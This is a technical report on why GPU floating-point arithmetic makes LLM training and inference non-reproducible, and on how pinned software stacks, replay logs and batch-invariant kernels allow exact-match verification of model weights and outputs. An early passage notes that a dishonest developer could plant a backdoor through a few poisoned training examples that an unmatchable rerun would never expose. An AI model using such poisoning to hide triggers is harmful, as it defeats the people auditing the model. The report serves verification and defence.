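# Bitwise-deterministic training and inference for large models: cost and feasibility

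## Why the same computation can give different bits

A computation is bitwise deterministic when repeating it gives exactly the same bits. Most ordinary software is deterministic by default. Large language models mostly are not, because developers train and serve them on graphics processors (GPUs) with software that does not guarantee identical results between runs. A chatbot user may get two different answers to the same question. The problem is more serious for anyone who wants to check where a model came from.

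Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the training data and code, and an outsider reruns the training to check that the weights follow from them. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with the most open releases, such as OLMo and Pythia, someone who follows the exact recipe gets slightly different weights and so cannot check the training. A dishonest developer could exploit this, because a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior set off by a trigger), and a rerun that never matches anyway will not expose them.

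Repeating a full training run can produce very different weights. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) retrained a released one-billion-parameter model using the original code, data order and identical starting weights, but they could not match the GPU type or exact library versions. After 69,369 training steps, the cosine similarity between their weights and the released ones was 0.110, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For two released runs with different random starting weights and data order, it was 0.0004. The distance between the rerun's weights and the released ones was 94% of the distance between unrelated models.

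A checker can respond to this in two ways, both of which use a replay, a recomputation from the stored inputs. Exact-match verification accepts a claimed result only if the replay is bitwise identical to it. Tolerance-based verification accepts the result if the replay differs by less than a set amount. That amount is hard to set in practice. For a smaller model, Chang and colleagues decided in advance that the rerun's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, should stay within 1% of the original's on every test set. Their honest rerun differed by up to 4.7%, and a second run of their own differed from their first by even more.

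### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers store most real numbers in floating point, as a sign, an exponent, and a fixed number of significant binary digits. The FP32 format takes 32 bits and has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. BF16 takes 16 bits and covers the same range of sizes, but has only eight significant binary digits. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078125, so 1.00012 rounds to 1. Language models still use BF16 heavily because it halves memory use and memory traffic.

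Every addition rounds its result to the nearest number the format can hold. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give a small example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Near 1 the BF16 numbers lie about 0.0078 apart, so adding anything smaller than half of that, about 0.0039, changes nothing:

- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 = 0.0043 + 1.0, which rounds up to 1.0078125.
- (0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 = 1.0 + 0.0027, which rounds down to 1.0.

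In the first line, the small numbers are added together before the large one, so their sum is not lost to rounding. In the second, each is added to the large number separately and rounded away. Exact addition is associative, meaning that (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but floating-point addition is not. FP32 gives the same answer in both orders here, but its finer rounding can still make order matter. For example, the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on the order in both formats. The error can also be large. In FP32, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1.

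Two machines that add the same numbers in the same order, with the same rounding rule at each step, get the same bits. The differences are therefore not random, and explaining them means explaining why the order changes.

### Where a language model adds numbers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The forward pass runs them through a stack of layers and produces a score for every possible next token. Most of the computing time goes to general matrix multiplication (GEMM), in which every output number is a sum of products, often several thousand of them. Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, takes a weighted sum over all of them, so that sum has more terms as the text gets longer. Training adds a backward pass, which computes a gradient for every weight, meaning how the model's error would change if that weight changed. Each gradient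 is a sum over all tokens in the training batch. An optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights, and the next step starts from the updated weights.

A kernel is a program that carries out one such operation on a GPU, and its author has to keep a lot of hardware busy. NVIDIA's H100 has 132 processor units, each with tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small matrices. If a GEMM's output is 1,024 by 1,024 numbers and each unit computes a tile of 128 by 128, there are only 64 tiles, so more than half of the units sit idle. The usual remedy, split-K, cuts each long sum into pieces, has different units add up the pieces, and combines the partial sums at the end. This is faster, but it changes the reduction order, which is the order and grouping in which many numbers are combined into one.

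Batching can also change the bits. Servers process several users' requests together for efficiency, and the number of requests sets the shape of the matrices. Libraries pick different kernels, tile sizes and splits for different shapes.

Large models also need more than one GPU, and there are four common ways to divide the work.

- In data parallelism, every GPU holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. During training the copies then add up their gradients.
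- Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer. Some of the cuts are harmless, because each GPU still computes complete sums for its part of the output. Others leave each GPU with a part of every sum, and the GPUs must then add these parts together.
- Context parallelism divides a long text among GPUs, and with it the sum in attention.
- Pipeline parallelism places whole layers on different GPUs, which pass their results down the line.

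Tensor and context parallelism split sums in the forward pass. Data parallelism does not, but it changes how many requests each GPU processes at once, which may change the kernel used. Pipeline parallelism does not split sums and need not change the batch, so it should not change the model's output. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran Mistral Small 3 with pipeline parallelism on one, two and four GPUs and got the same bits each time.

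### Atomic additions and orders that change

A kernel that uses atomic additions on floating-point numbers can give different bits each time it runs, even with the same inputs and settings. In atomic additions, parallel threads add their numbers to the same memory location in whatever order they arrive, and that order depends on memory delays, cache state, clock speed and even the temperature of the chip. The popular explanation for differing bits, that thousands of GPU threads run at once and finish in an unpredictable order, is true of these operations. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) examined how replacing atomic operations on GPUs with deterministic ones affects performance.

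Differences in thread timing explain much less of this nondeterminism than people think. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test that multiplies the same two BF16 matrices on a GPU a thousand times. Every result is bitwise identical, even though many threads take part. Kernel authors have found ways to combine partial sums in a fixed order with little loss of performance, and the forward pass of a language model normally needs no atomic additions. The main exception in these models is the backward pass of attention, where avoiding atomic additions slows the computation considerably.

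Cankaya ran models repeatedly in two common inference programs without switching on any determinism settings. The outputs were bitwise identical as long as the GPU model, software, number format and division among GPUs stayed the same. They matched even across physical cards from two cloud providers. All the exceptions came from models with compressed integer weights, and he traced them to particular kernels. One compressed version of the model Qwen3 8B repeated exactly with one kernel but not with another, whose source code calls an atomic addition.

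Autotuning can also change a program's answer between runs. An autotuner times several versions of a kernel on the machine and keeps the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated an identical search on one GPU, and the selected version changed for one of nine matrix shapes because timing noise can reorder versions with nearly equal speeds. Even if each version is deterministic, the program as a whole is not, unless someone records the choice and reuses it.

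Far more often, the order of operations is fixed for a given setup, but the setup changes. A different batch size, number of GPUs, library version or chip leads to a different kernel or a different way of splitting the work, and so to different rounding. To a user, this looks random. Someone who sends the same question to a server twice can't control how many other people are using it, so the batch size varies, which changes the last bits of the scores. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this varying load is the main reason nearly all public model servers are nondeterministic.

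The distinction matters for verification. If the order of additions depends only on things like batch size and library version, the operator can record those and a checker can reproduce the order later. The arrival order of atomic additions leaves no record, so the only workable fix is to avoid atomic additions.

### How one bit becomes a different answer or a different model

Rounding errors of this kind are tiny, and most have no visible effect on a model's output, but they can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. Greedy decoding involves no deliberate randomness, because the model always takes the most probable next token. Yuan and colleagues found that text generated this way still changed with the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU type. In one of their examples, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run, with the same model and question,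 gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model chose a different word.

The two runs probably differed at that point by only one rounding step in one number, even though the probabilities shifted by three percentage points. Probabilities in the ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 correspond to raw scores 0.125 apart, which is exactly the spacing of BF16 numbers between 16 and 32. Lowering the score of "know" by 0.125 and leaving the other scores unchanged reproduces the second run's percentages almost to the digit.

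Once one token differs, the model generates the rest of its answer from different text. Yuan and colleagues tested twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. For one small reasoning model under BF16, the standard deviation across these combinations was about 9 percentage points for accuracy, or fewer than three problems, and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. In FP32 this variation disappeared. The order of addition still changed, but the rounding errors were too small to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chose.

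Small differences matter more in training, because each step starts from the result of the last. Chang and colleagues compared three runs of a one-billion-parameter model with the same seed (the number that fixes all deliberate randomness), code, settings and starting weights. Two ran on one machine and the third on another machine with the same GPU model. After a single step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights already differed between runs, by a relative distance of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. By step 100 the distance was about 2 × 10⁻², nearly 8,000 times as large. It was almost the same whether or not the two runs shared a machine. The training log, which printed the loss (the error that training reduces) to four digits, showed no difference until somewhere between step 7 and step 26. The researchers suspect that the cause was the backward pass of attention, which added numbers in a varying order,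 but they did not isolate it.

How small can the first difference be? Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tried the smallest one possible. They trained a small image classifier deterministically, then trained it again after changing one weight by its last bit, a change as slight as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Over the first three passes through the data, the accuracies of the two models moved apart:

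| Passes through the data | One model | The other | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.74% | 25.56% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 33.45% | 31.12% | 2.33 |
| 3 | 41.27% | 30.85% | 10.42 |

The two trained models scored almost the same, 90.0% and 90.12%, but they were still different models. Over many repetitions, the one-bit change produced about as much variation between final models as new random starting weights did. Summers and Dinneen conclude that the source of a difference hardly matters, because the instability of training amplifies any difference to about the same level.

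Studies disagree about how long this sensitivity lasts. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) confirms that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make identical runs diverge, but reports that the effect fades quickly as training continues. Summers and Dinneen found a slow decline, with models varying nearly as much when the differences began after 50 of 500 passes as when they began at the start. The first study mainly measured the distance between networks and the second measured the spread of final accuracy, which may explain the different results. The disagreement matters little for exact-match verification, because a single wrong bit fails the check whenever it occurs in training.

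### Four kinds of sameness

People use "deterministic" for several properties, so claims about determinism are hard to compare without knowing which property each one concerns. The four that matter here run roughly from easiest to hardest to achieve, and a system can have one without the next.

Run-to-run determinism means that the same program gives identical bits each time it runs on the same hardware with the same configuration. A "deterministic mode" in machine-learning software usually offers this.

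Batch invariance means that a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests the GPU processes with it. A computation can lack this property and still give the same bits on every run, as Thinking Machines Lab shows with one matrix product. The test multiplies a single row by a matrix, then multiplies 2,048 rows, starting with that same row, by the same matrix. The two results for the shared row would be equal in exact arithmetic, but on a GPU they differed by up to 1,669.25, and by exactly the same amount every time the script ran on that setup. (The difference is so large because the partial sums in this example reach about a billion before they nearly cancel.) *CERTISUM* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a whole model, Qwen3-8B, run in BF16 with deterministic settings on. The model repeated its replies to 32 questions exactly, down to the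 probabilities, when it processed the questions one at a time, but 3 of the 32 replies changed when it processed them in groups of four. Kernels that use one reduction order for every batch size remove this problem.

Layout invariance means that the result does not depend on how the work is divided among GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026) that batch invariance does not guarantee it. To sum four products, one GPU might compute ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄, while two GPUs under tensor parallelism compute p₁ + p₂ and p₃ + p₄ separately and then add the halves. The grouping differs regardless of batch size. Zhang and colleagues ran the same prompts on one, two, four and eight GPUs and got four different sets of outputs, a variation that batch-invariant kernels cannot remove. Layout affects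 training too. Rhyner and colleagues trained a model on two GPUs, and a repeat of the run matched bit for bit. When they trained it on four, the loss took a different course.

Deterministic settings do not provide hardware invariance, which means getting the same result on different chip models or vendors. *OPEN-1B* treats hardware invariance as a separate and stronger property, and *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that models trained on two GPU generations can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions. One cause is the choice of kernel. Cooper and colleagues ran seven FP32 matrix products through cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library, on the company's A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. None of the products had identical results on all three. Where results differed between two GPUs, at least 88% of the output numbers were different, though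 by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. Some products had identical results on two of the GPUs, apparently because the library selected the same kernel on both.

Even with layout invariance, which fixes the order of addition on every number of GPUs, results can differ between chips because chips can round differently. One processor may compute a × b + c with a single rounding where another rounds twice. Apple's GPUs replace the smallest floating-point numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Tensor cores also differ in their internal rounding, even between generations from one maker. Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base in a 4-bit format, once on a single AMD GPU and once on a single NVIDIA GPU, using each vendor's own matrix kernels. The runs started from the same weights and used the same data in the same order, but their losses differed from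 the first step, before either run had updated a weight.

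## Pinning the software stack and recording what decides the result

The way to get the same bits twice with the least overhead is to keep the fast kernels and recreate the conditions under which they ran. If those conditions fix the order of every addition, a second run repeats every rounding. This requires pinning the hardware model, drivers, libraries, compiler and settings to recorded versions, and logging whatever changes while the system runs. The model runs at its usual speed, apart from the time it takes to write the log. The method suits inference better than training, because no log can capture the order of the atomic additions that training software commonly uses in the backward pass.

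### What to record

Cankaya lists five things a checker needs to repeat an inference run: the chip model, the exact weights, the division of work among GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at every forward pass. His list covers only the arithmetic. A server that picks tokens at random must also record its seeds, and one that uses an autotuner must record the autotuner's selections.

| Condition | What it decides |
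|---|---|
| Chip model | How the tensor cores group and round products, and which kernels the library picks |
| Exact weights and number format | The numbers that go in, and the kernel that unpacks them if they are compressed |
| Division among GPUs | Where long sums are cut, and the order in which GPUs combine the parts |
| Library, driver and compiler versions | Which kernels exist, and the rules for choosing among them |
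| Batch size at every forward pass | The shape of the matrices, and through it the kernel, tile size and split |
| Random seeds | Which token the program draws when it samples |
| Autotuner choices | Which of several almost equally fast kernels runs |

Some of these are easy to record too loosely. "Qwen3 8B with 4-bit weights" does not identify a specific computation, because there are several ways to quantize a model (store its weights in fewer bits) and several kernels that can unpack the quantized weights. The log has to include both the format and the kernel.

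The number of GPUs alone doesn't show how the work is divided among them. Many servers handle prefill, in which the model reads a whole prompt at once, separately from decoding, in which it generates one token per request at each step. The two stages may use different layouts, so Cankaya asks for both. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) point out in *BlockLock* that when GPUs add their partial sums together, NVIDIA's communication library chooses the pattern of exchange based on the size of the data and how the GPUs are connected, so the record should include the wiring too. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* similarly advises keeping the layout, the number of GPUs and the library versions the same when training on the company's chips.

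A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but on a shared server it may not fix which request gets which number. If all requests draw from one generator, a new request can change the numbers the others get. The checklist in *BlockLock* therefore includes linking the generator's state to each request and fixing the rules for breaking ties and ending an answer.

### How well recording works

Cankaya used unmodified versions of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code. His repeated runs matched bit for bit when the setup stayed the same. Most of his prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. He compared the log-probabilities of tokens between runs, and in Transformers he also compared some internal values, such as the hidden states that pass from layer to layer. He measured differences by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared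 differences, which is zero only when every value matches. When he compared decoding under different conditions, he fed the same tokens to both runs so that a change in one token could not alter the tokens after it.

In one test with fixed conditions, he ran Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven GPU models, and the distance between repeats was exactly zero at all three batch sizes he tried. Two versions of the A100 also gave the same bits as each other, as did two versions of the H100 and the H200. The A40 did not match the A100, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, so logging only the generation is not enough.

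The only exceptions were models with compressed integer weights. The failure in Qwen3 8B came from the exllama kernel, which vLLM falls back on when the Marlin kernel is switched off. Cankaya also tested contexts of about 120,000 tokens on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Only Kimi-K2-Thinking failed to give repeatable results, and he traced the failure to the unpacking of its 4-bit weights.

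He then kept one request unchanged and varied the others in its batch. The result usually changed with the number of other requests, but never with their text. In prefill, the effect faded as prompts grew and disappeared above about 4,000 tokens, apparently because the library used a single kernel at those lengths. In decoding, neighboring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical bits, but this became rarer with longer text. These patterns depend on the kernels in use, so an operator can't rely on them and has to log the batch size.

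A checker who uses a different chip and allows for some error can catch some false claims but miss others. Cankaya tested this by replaying A100 runs on an H100, and in some tests H100 runs on an A100. During prefill, using the wrong attention code produced a difference 10.5 times as large as changing the chip alone. Using the wrong batch size produced a difference only 1.08 times as large, which is too close to notice, so a checker can detect a false batch size only when the replay is otherwise exact.

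Cankaya concludes that inference in these programs is deterministic unless a kernel uses atomic additions. That may be true, but an operator can't always tell which kernels use them. Qi and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on an H100 with one request at a time, the same 117-token prompt and greedy decoding. Three runs with ordinary settings produced three different texts. PyTorch, the library developers use to write most large models, had selected an attention kernel from cuDNN, a closed NVIDIA library. When the researchers disabled that kernel and a reduced-precision mode called TF32, all runs matched bit for bit. They did not establish what inside the kernel caused the variation. Cankaya's runs may never have used this kernel, since one of his typical setups paired Transformers with a separate attention library.

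The documentation would not have helped, because PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists the forward pass of cuDNN attention as deterministic. Switching on PyTorch's deterministic mode would have avoided the problem, possibly with some loss of speed, because it disables this kernel even for inference. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of inference, also found variation with a fixed model and input. Four of 20 repeated runs gave different tokens from the first run, although the fingerprints of the model's weights agreed every time.

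An operator should therefore test a pinned stack before relying on it. Repeating a single request is a quick first test, but Qi and colleagues warn that passing it is not enough, because other prompt lengths, batch sizes and GPU layouts may call other kernels. The test has to cover the lengths, sizes and layouts that the server will use.

### Library versions and autotuners

Each release of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, comes with a version of cuBLAS. Cankaya compared A100 machines running CUDA 12.8 and 12.9 and found identical bits in all 29 layers he sampled. Between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, however, the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B differed by 1 to 5% of their size, and the differences accumulated from layer to layer. These differences are larger than a single rounding could cause, since even in BF16 one rounding changes a number by at most about 0.4%.

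He attributes both results to the choice of kernels. NVIDIA's notes for the first update list no additions for the A100, while the notes for cuBLAS 12.0 describe changes to the available kernels that also affect how the library chooses among them. Minor firmware differences had no effect in his tests.

NVIDIA does not guarantee that cuBLAS results will stay the same after an update. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a user quotes the cuBLAS manual, which guarantees the same bits at every run only within one toolkit version, on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of processor units. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results even between individual commits, the small changes that developers make between releases. vLLM's *Reproducibility* limits the guarantee to the same hardware and the same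 vLLM version. A log entry such as "CUDA 12" is therefore too vague, and an operator who wants to treat two versions as equivalent has to test them on the model and chip in question.

Autotuners can change the result even when every version number stays the same. NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, part of the guide to its TensorRT software for optimizing models, warns that building the same model twice will typically not give bit-identical results, because timing noise affects the choice of kernels. TensorRT can save its choices in an editable cache file and reuse them in the next build, so that file belongs in the record along with the version numbers.

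A PyTorch developer tested the same effect directly by running models once normally and once with the autotuner's timings deliberately distorted, according to the commit message *verify determinism with inductor benchmark script*. The outputs of a BERT language model and an image classifier changed, but those of a small GPT-2 model did not. In deterministic mode, the changes disappeared. The same effect may explain a report in the PyTorch forum thread *Inconsistent Results with torch.compile on Identical Environments and GPUs*. A user could generate identical images on different machines until they turned on PyTorch's compiler, which can autotune kernels. The images then differed, even with the same seeds and installed software. Nobody in the thread established the cause.

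### A log entry for one decoding step

Most of the conditions change rarely, so an operator can write them once in a manifest and give it a number. Manifest 17 might list two H100s under tensor parallelism, a hash of the weight files, BF16, vLLM 0.11.2, PyTorch 2.9, CUDA 12.8, the driver version, the seed rules and the autotuner's cache file. A log entry then needs only that number and whatever is particular to the step. Suppose that a server is generating text for 20 users:

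| Field | Example | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest number | 17 | 4 |
| Step number | 48,211,904 | 8 |
| Prompts being read | 0 | 2 |
| Requests being decoded | 20 | 2 |

Each step adds a 16-byte entry to the log. If a step lasts 11 milliseconds, the server completes about 7.9 million steps a day, and the log grows by about 126 MB.

That is enough only when every request in the step is at the same stage. Many servers use continuous batching, in which a new request joins as soon as there is room, so one forward pass may process one user's prompt while generating tokens for others. Cankaya notes that the operator must then record the stage and length of each request, because these determine the shapes of the kernels' inputs. With 8 bytes to identify each request and 4 for its stage and length, 20 requests add 240 bytes. The entry grows to 256 bytes and the log to about 2 GB a day, so a year's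 log still fits on a one-terabyte disk.

The checker also needs something to compare the replay with. Cankaya suggests hashing a single set of values from late in the computation, such as the last layer's hidden state at the last token, since almost any earlier difference would change those values. If answers average 600 tokens, this server finishes about 260,000 of them a day, and storing a 32-byte hash for each takes only about 8 MB. The prompts and answers also need storage, but many operators already keep those.

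Existing software can do part of this. vLLM has an option that logs, at every step, the number of requests in prefill and in decoding and the number of tokens in each group. It does not log the length of each request, so steps that mix prefill and decoding need additional logging. Replay also takes some extra programming, because the checker has to impose the recorded batches. vLLM has a setting that makes its scheduling deterministic when it processes a fixed set of requests offline, but this does not recreate the batches that formed on a live server as requests arrived and finished.

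In Cankaya's tests, the text of the other requests in the batch did not affect the result, so a checker could replace it with dummy text of the same length. This is less safe for mixture-of-experts models. Qi and colleagues point out that in some of these models each subnetwork accepts only a limited number of tokens and drops the rest, so one user's text can affect another's result. Operators of such models should keep the whole batch.

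### How pinning fails

A pinned stack is usable only while compatible hardware is available. Someone may want to check a model years after its release, when the original chips are no longer in data centers. The pinned software often cannot run on newer chips, and updating it eventually means losing support for the original ones. It helps a little that some GPU models produce matching results, since an H200 might replace an H100 if it can run the same libraries. Cankaya has also written a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor.

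Closed libraries are another weak point. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how cuBLAS chooses a kernel for a given matrix shape, so he had to query the library for each shape and store the results. An operator could keep such a catalog with the manifest, since hundreds of thousands of shapes take up only a few megabytes. However, a kernel's identifier does not specify the order in which the kernel adds numbers. The checker still needs the library itself, so the operator should archive the library file as well as its version number.

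Operators that serve the public also cannot keep old software on their live servers forever, because they have to install security updates, and some updates correct wrong answers. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.1 Update 2* describes a group of cuBLAS fixes as critical because the faults could cause incorrect results, hangs or invalid memory access. Operators can update the live servers and keep the old stack on an isolated machine used only for replays, but they then have to keep a separate copy of every stack they have ever used.

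Even a replay with the old library may not reproduce every fault. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* describes a split-K error that arose for certain ways of dividing a sum into unequal pieces. Such an error depends on the shape of the computation, so a replay with the old library should reproduce it. But another entry describes a fault on Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. Certain kernels that add a matrix product to an existing matrix could give wrong results when the GPU was also running other work. The fault affected CUDA 12.8 through 13.2 and could occur in BF16. A replay on an idle machine may give the correct answer and so fail to match the original. An honest operator would then look dishonest, and the log described above would not explain the mismatch because it does not record what else the GPU was doing.

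A cloud provider controls part of the configuration and may update a driver, replace a GPU with a different version, or place a job on machines with different wiring. The two providers in Cankaya's tests had different CUDA versions, and his results matched only because that particular update did not change the A100's kernels. Qi and colleagues treat any change to hardware, drivers, libraries or batch shapes as a new deployment that needs retesting. A server can at least check its configuration against its manifest whenever it starts, and exit if something has changed.

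### What containers and reproducible builds add

A container packages a program with its libraries and settings, so that the same files run on every machine. If the container is archived, a checker does not have to find old versions of PyTorch, vLLM or cuBLAS, and can use a hash to tell whether anyone has altered the package. But the container normally uses the host machine's GPU driver, and it does not fix the chip or the wiring. The driver can affect the result because some programs ship kernels in an intermediate form, which the driver compiles for the machine's GPU. A container also does not fix an autotuner's choices unless it includes the autotuner's cache file and the program has to use that file.

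Reproducible builds let a checker confirm that a model's training or serving program came from the source code that the developer released. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a bitwise identical program. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes how projects such as Debian and NixOS developed the practice to guard against compromised build servers, which could insert malicious code that is not in the published source. A checker cannot verify cuBLAS this way because NVIDIA does not publish its source. The checker can confirm only that both sides have the same file.

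Two people can also run identical programs and get different numbers, because a reproducible build fixes the program but not how the GPU executes it. Hatta wants to extend reproducible builds to whole AI systems. Developers would list every input in machine-readable form, including the exact training data, the seeds and a verifiable description of the tools and hardware. They would then either tie the result to that hardware or supply replacements for the operations whose results vary. He notes that even the most complete class of release under the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which covers 17 components, does not ensure that rebuilding the model will produce identical weights.

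A live server's batch sizes vary with demand, so they can't be listed in advance with the other inputs. The operator has to either record them as they occur or change the kernels so that batch size no longer affects the results.

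## Making a model's output independent of the batch

With batch-invariant kernels, a request produces the same bits whether it runs alone or alongside fifty others. The operator no longer has to log batch sizes, and a checker can replay a single request without rebuilding its batch. The rest of the stack must still stay pinned, because a new chip or library version can change the bits. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang both have a mode that uses such kernels, but it slows them down and does not yet work for every model.

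### How other users change a reply

Even at temperature zero, the setting for greedy decoding, a reply can depend on how busy the server is. The number of waiting requests sets the batch size, which changes how kernels group their additions. Different groupings round differently, and this can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

The batch affects several parts of a model's computation at once. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from current servers. The attention kernel splits its sums into more or fewer pieces depending on the batch. Mixture-of-experts layers use the settings tuned for the nearest batch size. When GPUs share a model, the method used to add up their partial results depends on how much data they must exchange.

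*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that, on a single GPU in BF16, running a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed the most probable next token for 1.0% of prompts. A long reply has hundreds of tokens, and such a change can occur at any of them.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every reply. At the next token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

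Average accuracy can stay nearly constant even when a model's replies change with server load. Xin and colleagues ran a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the 1,319 math word problems in the GSM8K test at three levels of load, using SGLang's ordinary settings. The reply text changed for 790 problems and the final answer for 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

### A sum split three ways

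Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and adds eight numbers: 100 followed by seven 0.4s. The exact total is 102.8. The machine has four cores, and its kernel is designed to keep all of them busy. With four requests in the batch, each core adds up one request's numbers. With fewer requests, several cores share each sum.

| Requests in the batch | Cores per sum | Partial sums | Result |
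|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 and 1.6 | 102 |
| 1 | 4 | 100, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 | 103 |

A single core starts from 100 and stays there, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time it adds 0.4. With two cores, the second adds four 0.4s to get 1.6, and the combined total of 101.6 rounds to 102. With four cores, the other three each get 0.8, and adding these to 100 one at a time, rounding after each step, gives 101, 102 and then 103. Each result repeats exactly if the batch size is the same, but a user who can't see the batch size can get 100, 102 or 103 for the same question.

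The kernel is batch invariant if it uses the same one of these groupings at every batch size. It could always give each sum to one core, which leaves three cores idle when there is only one request. Or it could always cut each sum into four pieces, which one core would work through in turn when the machine is busy. Batch invariance does not make a result more accurate. A kernel that always returns 100 is batch invariant, but 100 is further from the exact total than the other results.

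### One order for every batch size

Only operations that add numbers together need new kernels. In a typical language model on one GPU, these are RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

RMSNorm rescales the row of numbers that represents a token, so that rows have similar sizes. If the row is x₁ to xₙ and the learned weights are w₁ to wₙ, each output is

wᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n).

The sum of squares is the only part where order matters. A batch-invariant kernel gives each row to one processor unit, which adds the squares in a fixed order. Each unit handles several rows in turn if there are more rows than units, and some units stay idle if there are fewer. An ordinary kernel might split rows across the idle units. Leaving them idle usually loses little time, since a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

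For small batches, an ordinary matrix multiplication library may use split-K, switch to a smaller tensor-core instruction that can add the products in a different order, or switch to a kernel that does not use tensor cores. Thinking Machines Lab's kernel uses the same tile shape and instruction for every batch size and never uses split-K. With few requests, much of each tile is empty, so the GPU wastes work. But a language model's weight matrices are wide, so there are usually enough tiles to occupy the GPU without splitting any sums.

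Using a single tile shape is safe but can be stricter than necessary. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain that without split-K, the tile size determines which thread computes each output number but need not change the order in which the products are added. That order depends on how many products one tensor-core instruction combines before rounding, how its result joins the running total, and where the kernel splits the sum. They compiled 6,304 versions of an FP16 GEMM for NVIDIA's GB300, and all gave the same bits. On an AMD chip, however, 72 versions gave four different results, so an engineer has to check before treating two versions as equivalent.

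Attention is harder to make independent of the batch because a server can process the same text in different portions. It may process a prompt all at once or in chunks. It may also reuse keys and values (lists of numbers that attention computes for each token) stored in a KV cache from an earlier request that began with the same text. Attention's output for a token should be bitwise identical however the server divided up the text before it.

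Some kernels process cached tokens and new tokens separately, which changes how the tokens are grouped. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. It needs three blocks for the cached tokens (32, 32 and 16) and two for the new ones (32 and 16), whereas all 128 tokens together would fill four. Thinking Machines Lab solves this by writing the new keys and values into the cache first, so that the kernel always works through one continuous list.

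Long texts cause another problem. When a model generates one token for one user, the GPU is underused unless several of its processor units share the sum over earlier tokens. Ordinary kernels usually choose a number of pieces and divide the text evenly. With four pieces, a 1,000-token text is cut every 250 tokens. If the server computes the same token while reading a 1,200-token prompt, the text is cut every 300 tokens, so the token's sum is grouped differently.

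The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. If each piece covers 256 tokens, the cuts always come after tokens 256, 512, 768 and so on. A text of 1,000 tokens then has three full pieces and one of 232, and any additional tokens fill the last piece before starting a new one.

The server's scheduler must also split prompts only at these cuts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, the post that introduced SGLang's deterministic mode, gives an example with two 6,000-token prompts on a server that processes up to 8,192 tokens at once and uses pieces of 2,048. An ordinary scheduler would process the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, stopping 144 tokens into the second prompt's second piece, so the stopping point would depend on the length of the other prompt. In deterministic mode, SGLang processes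 only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next round.

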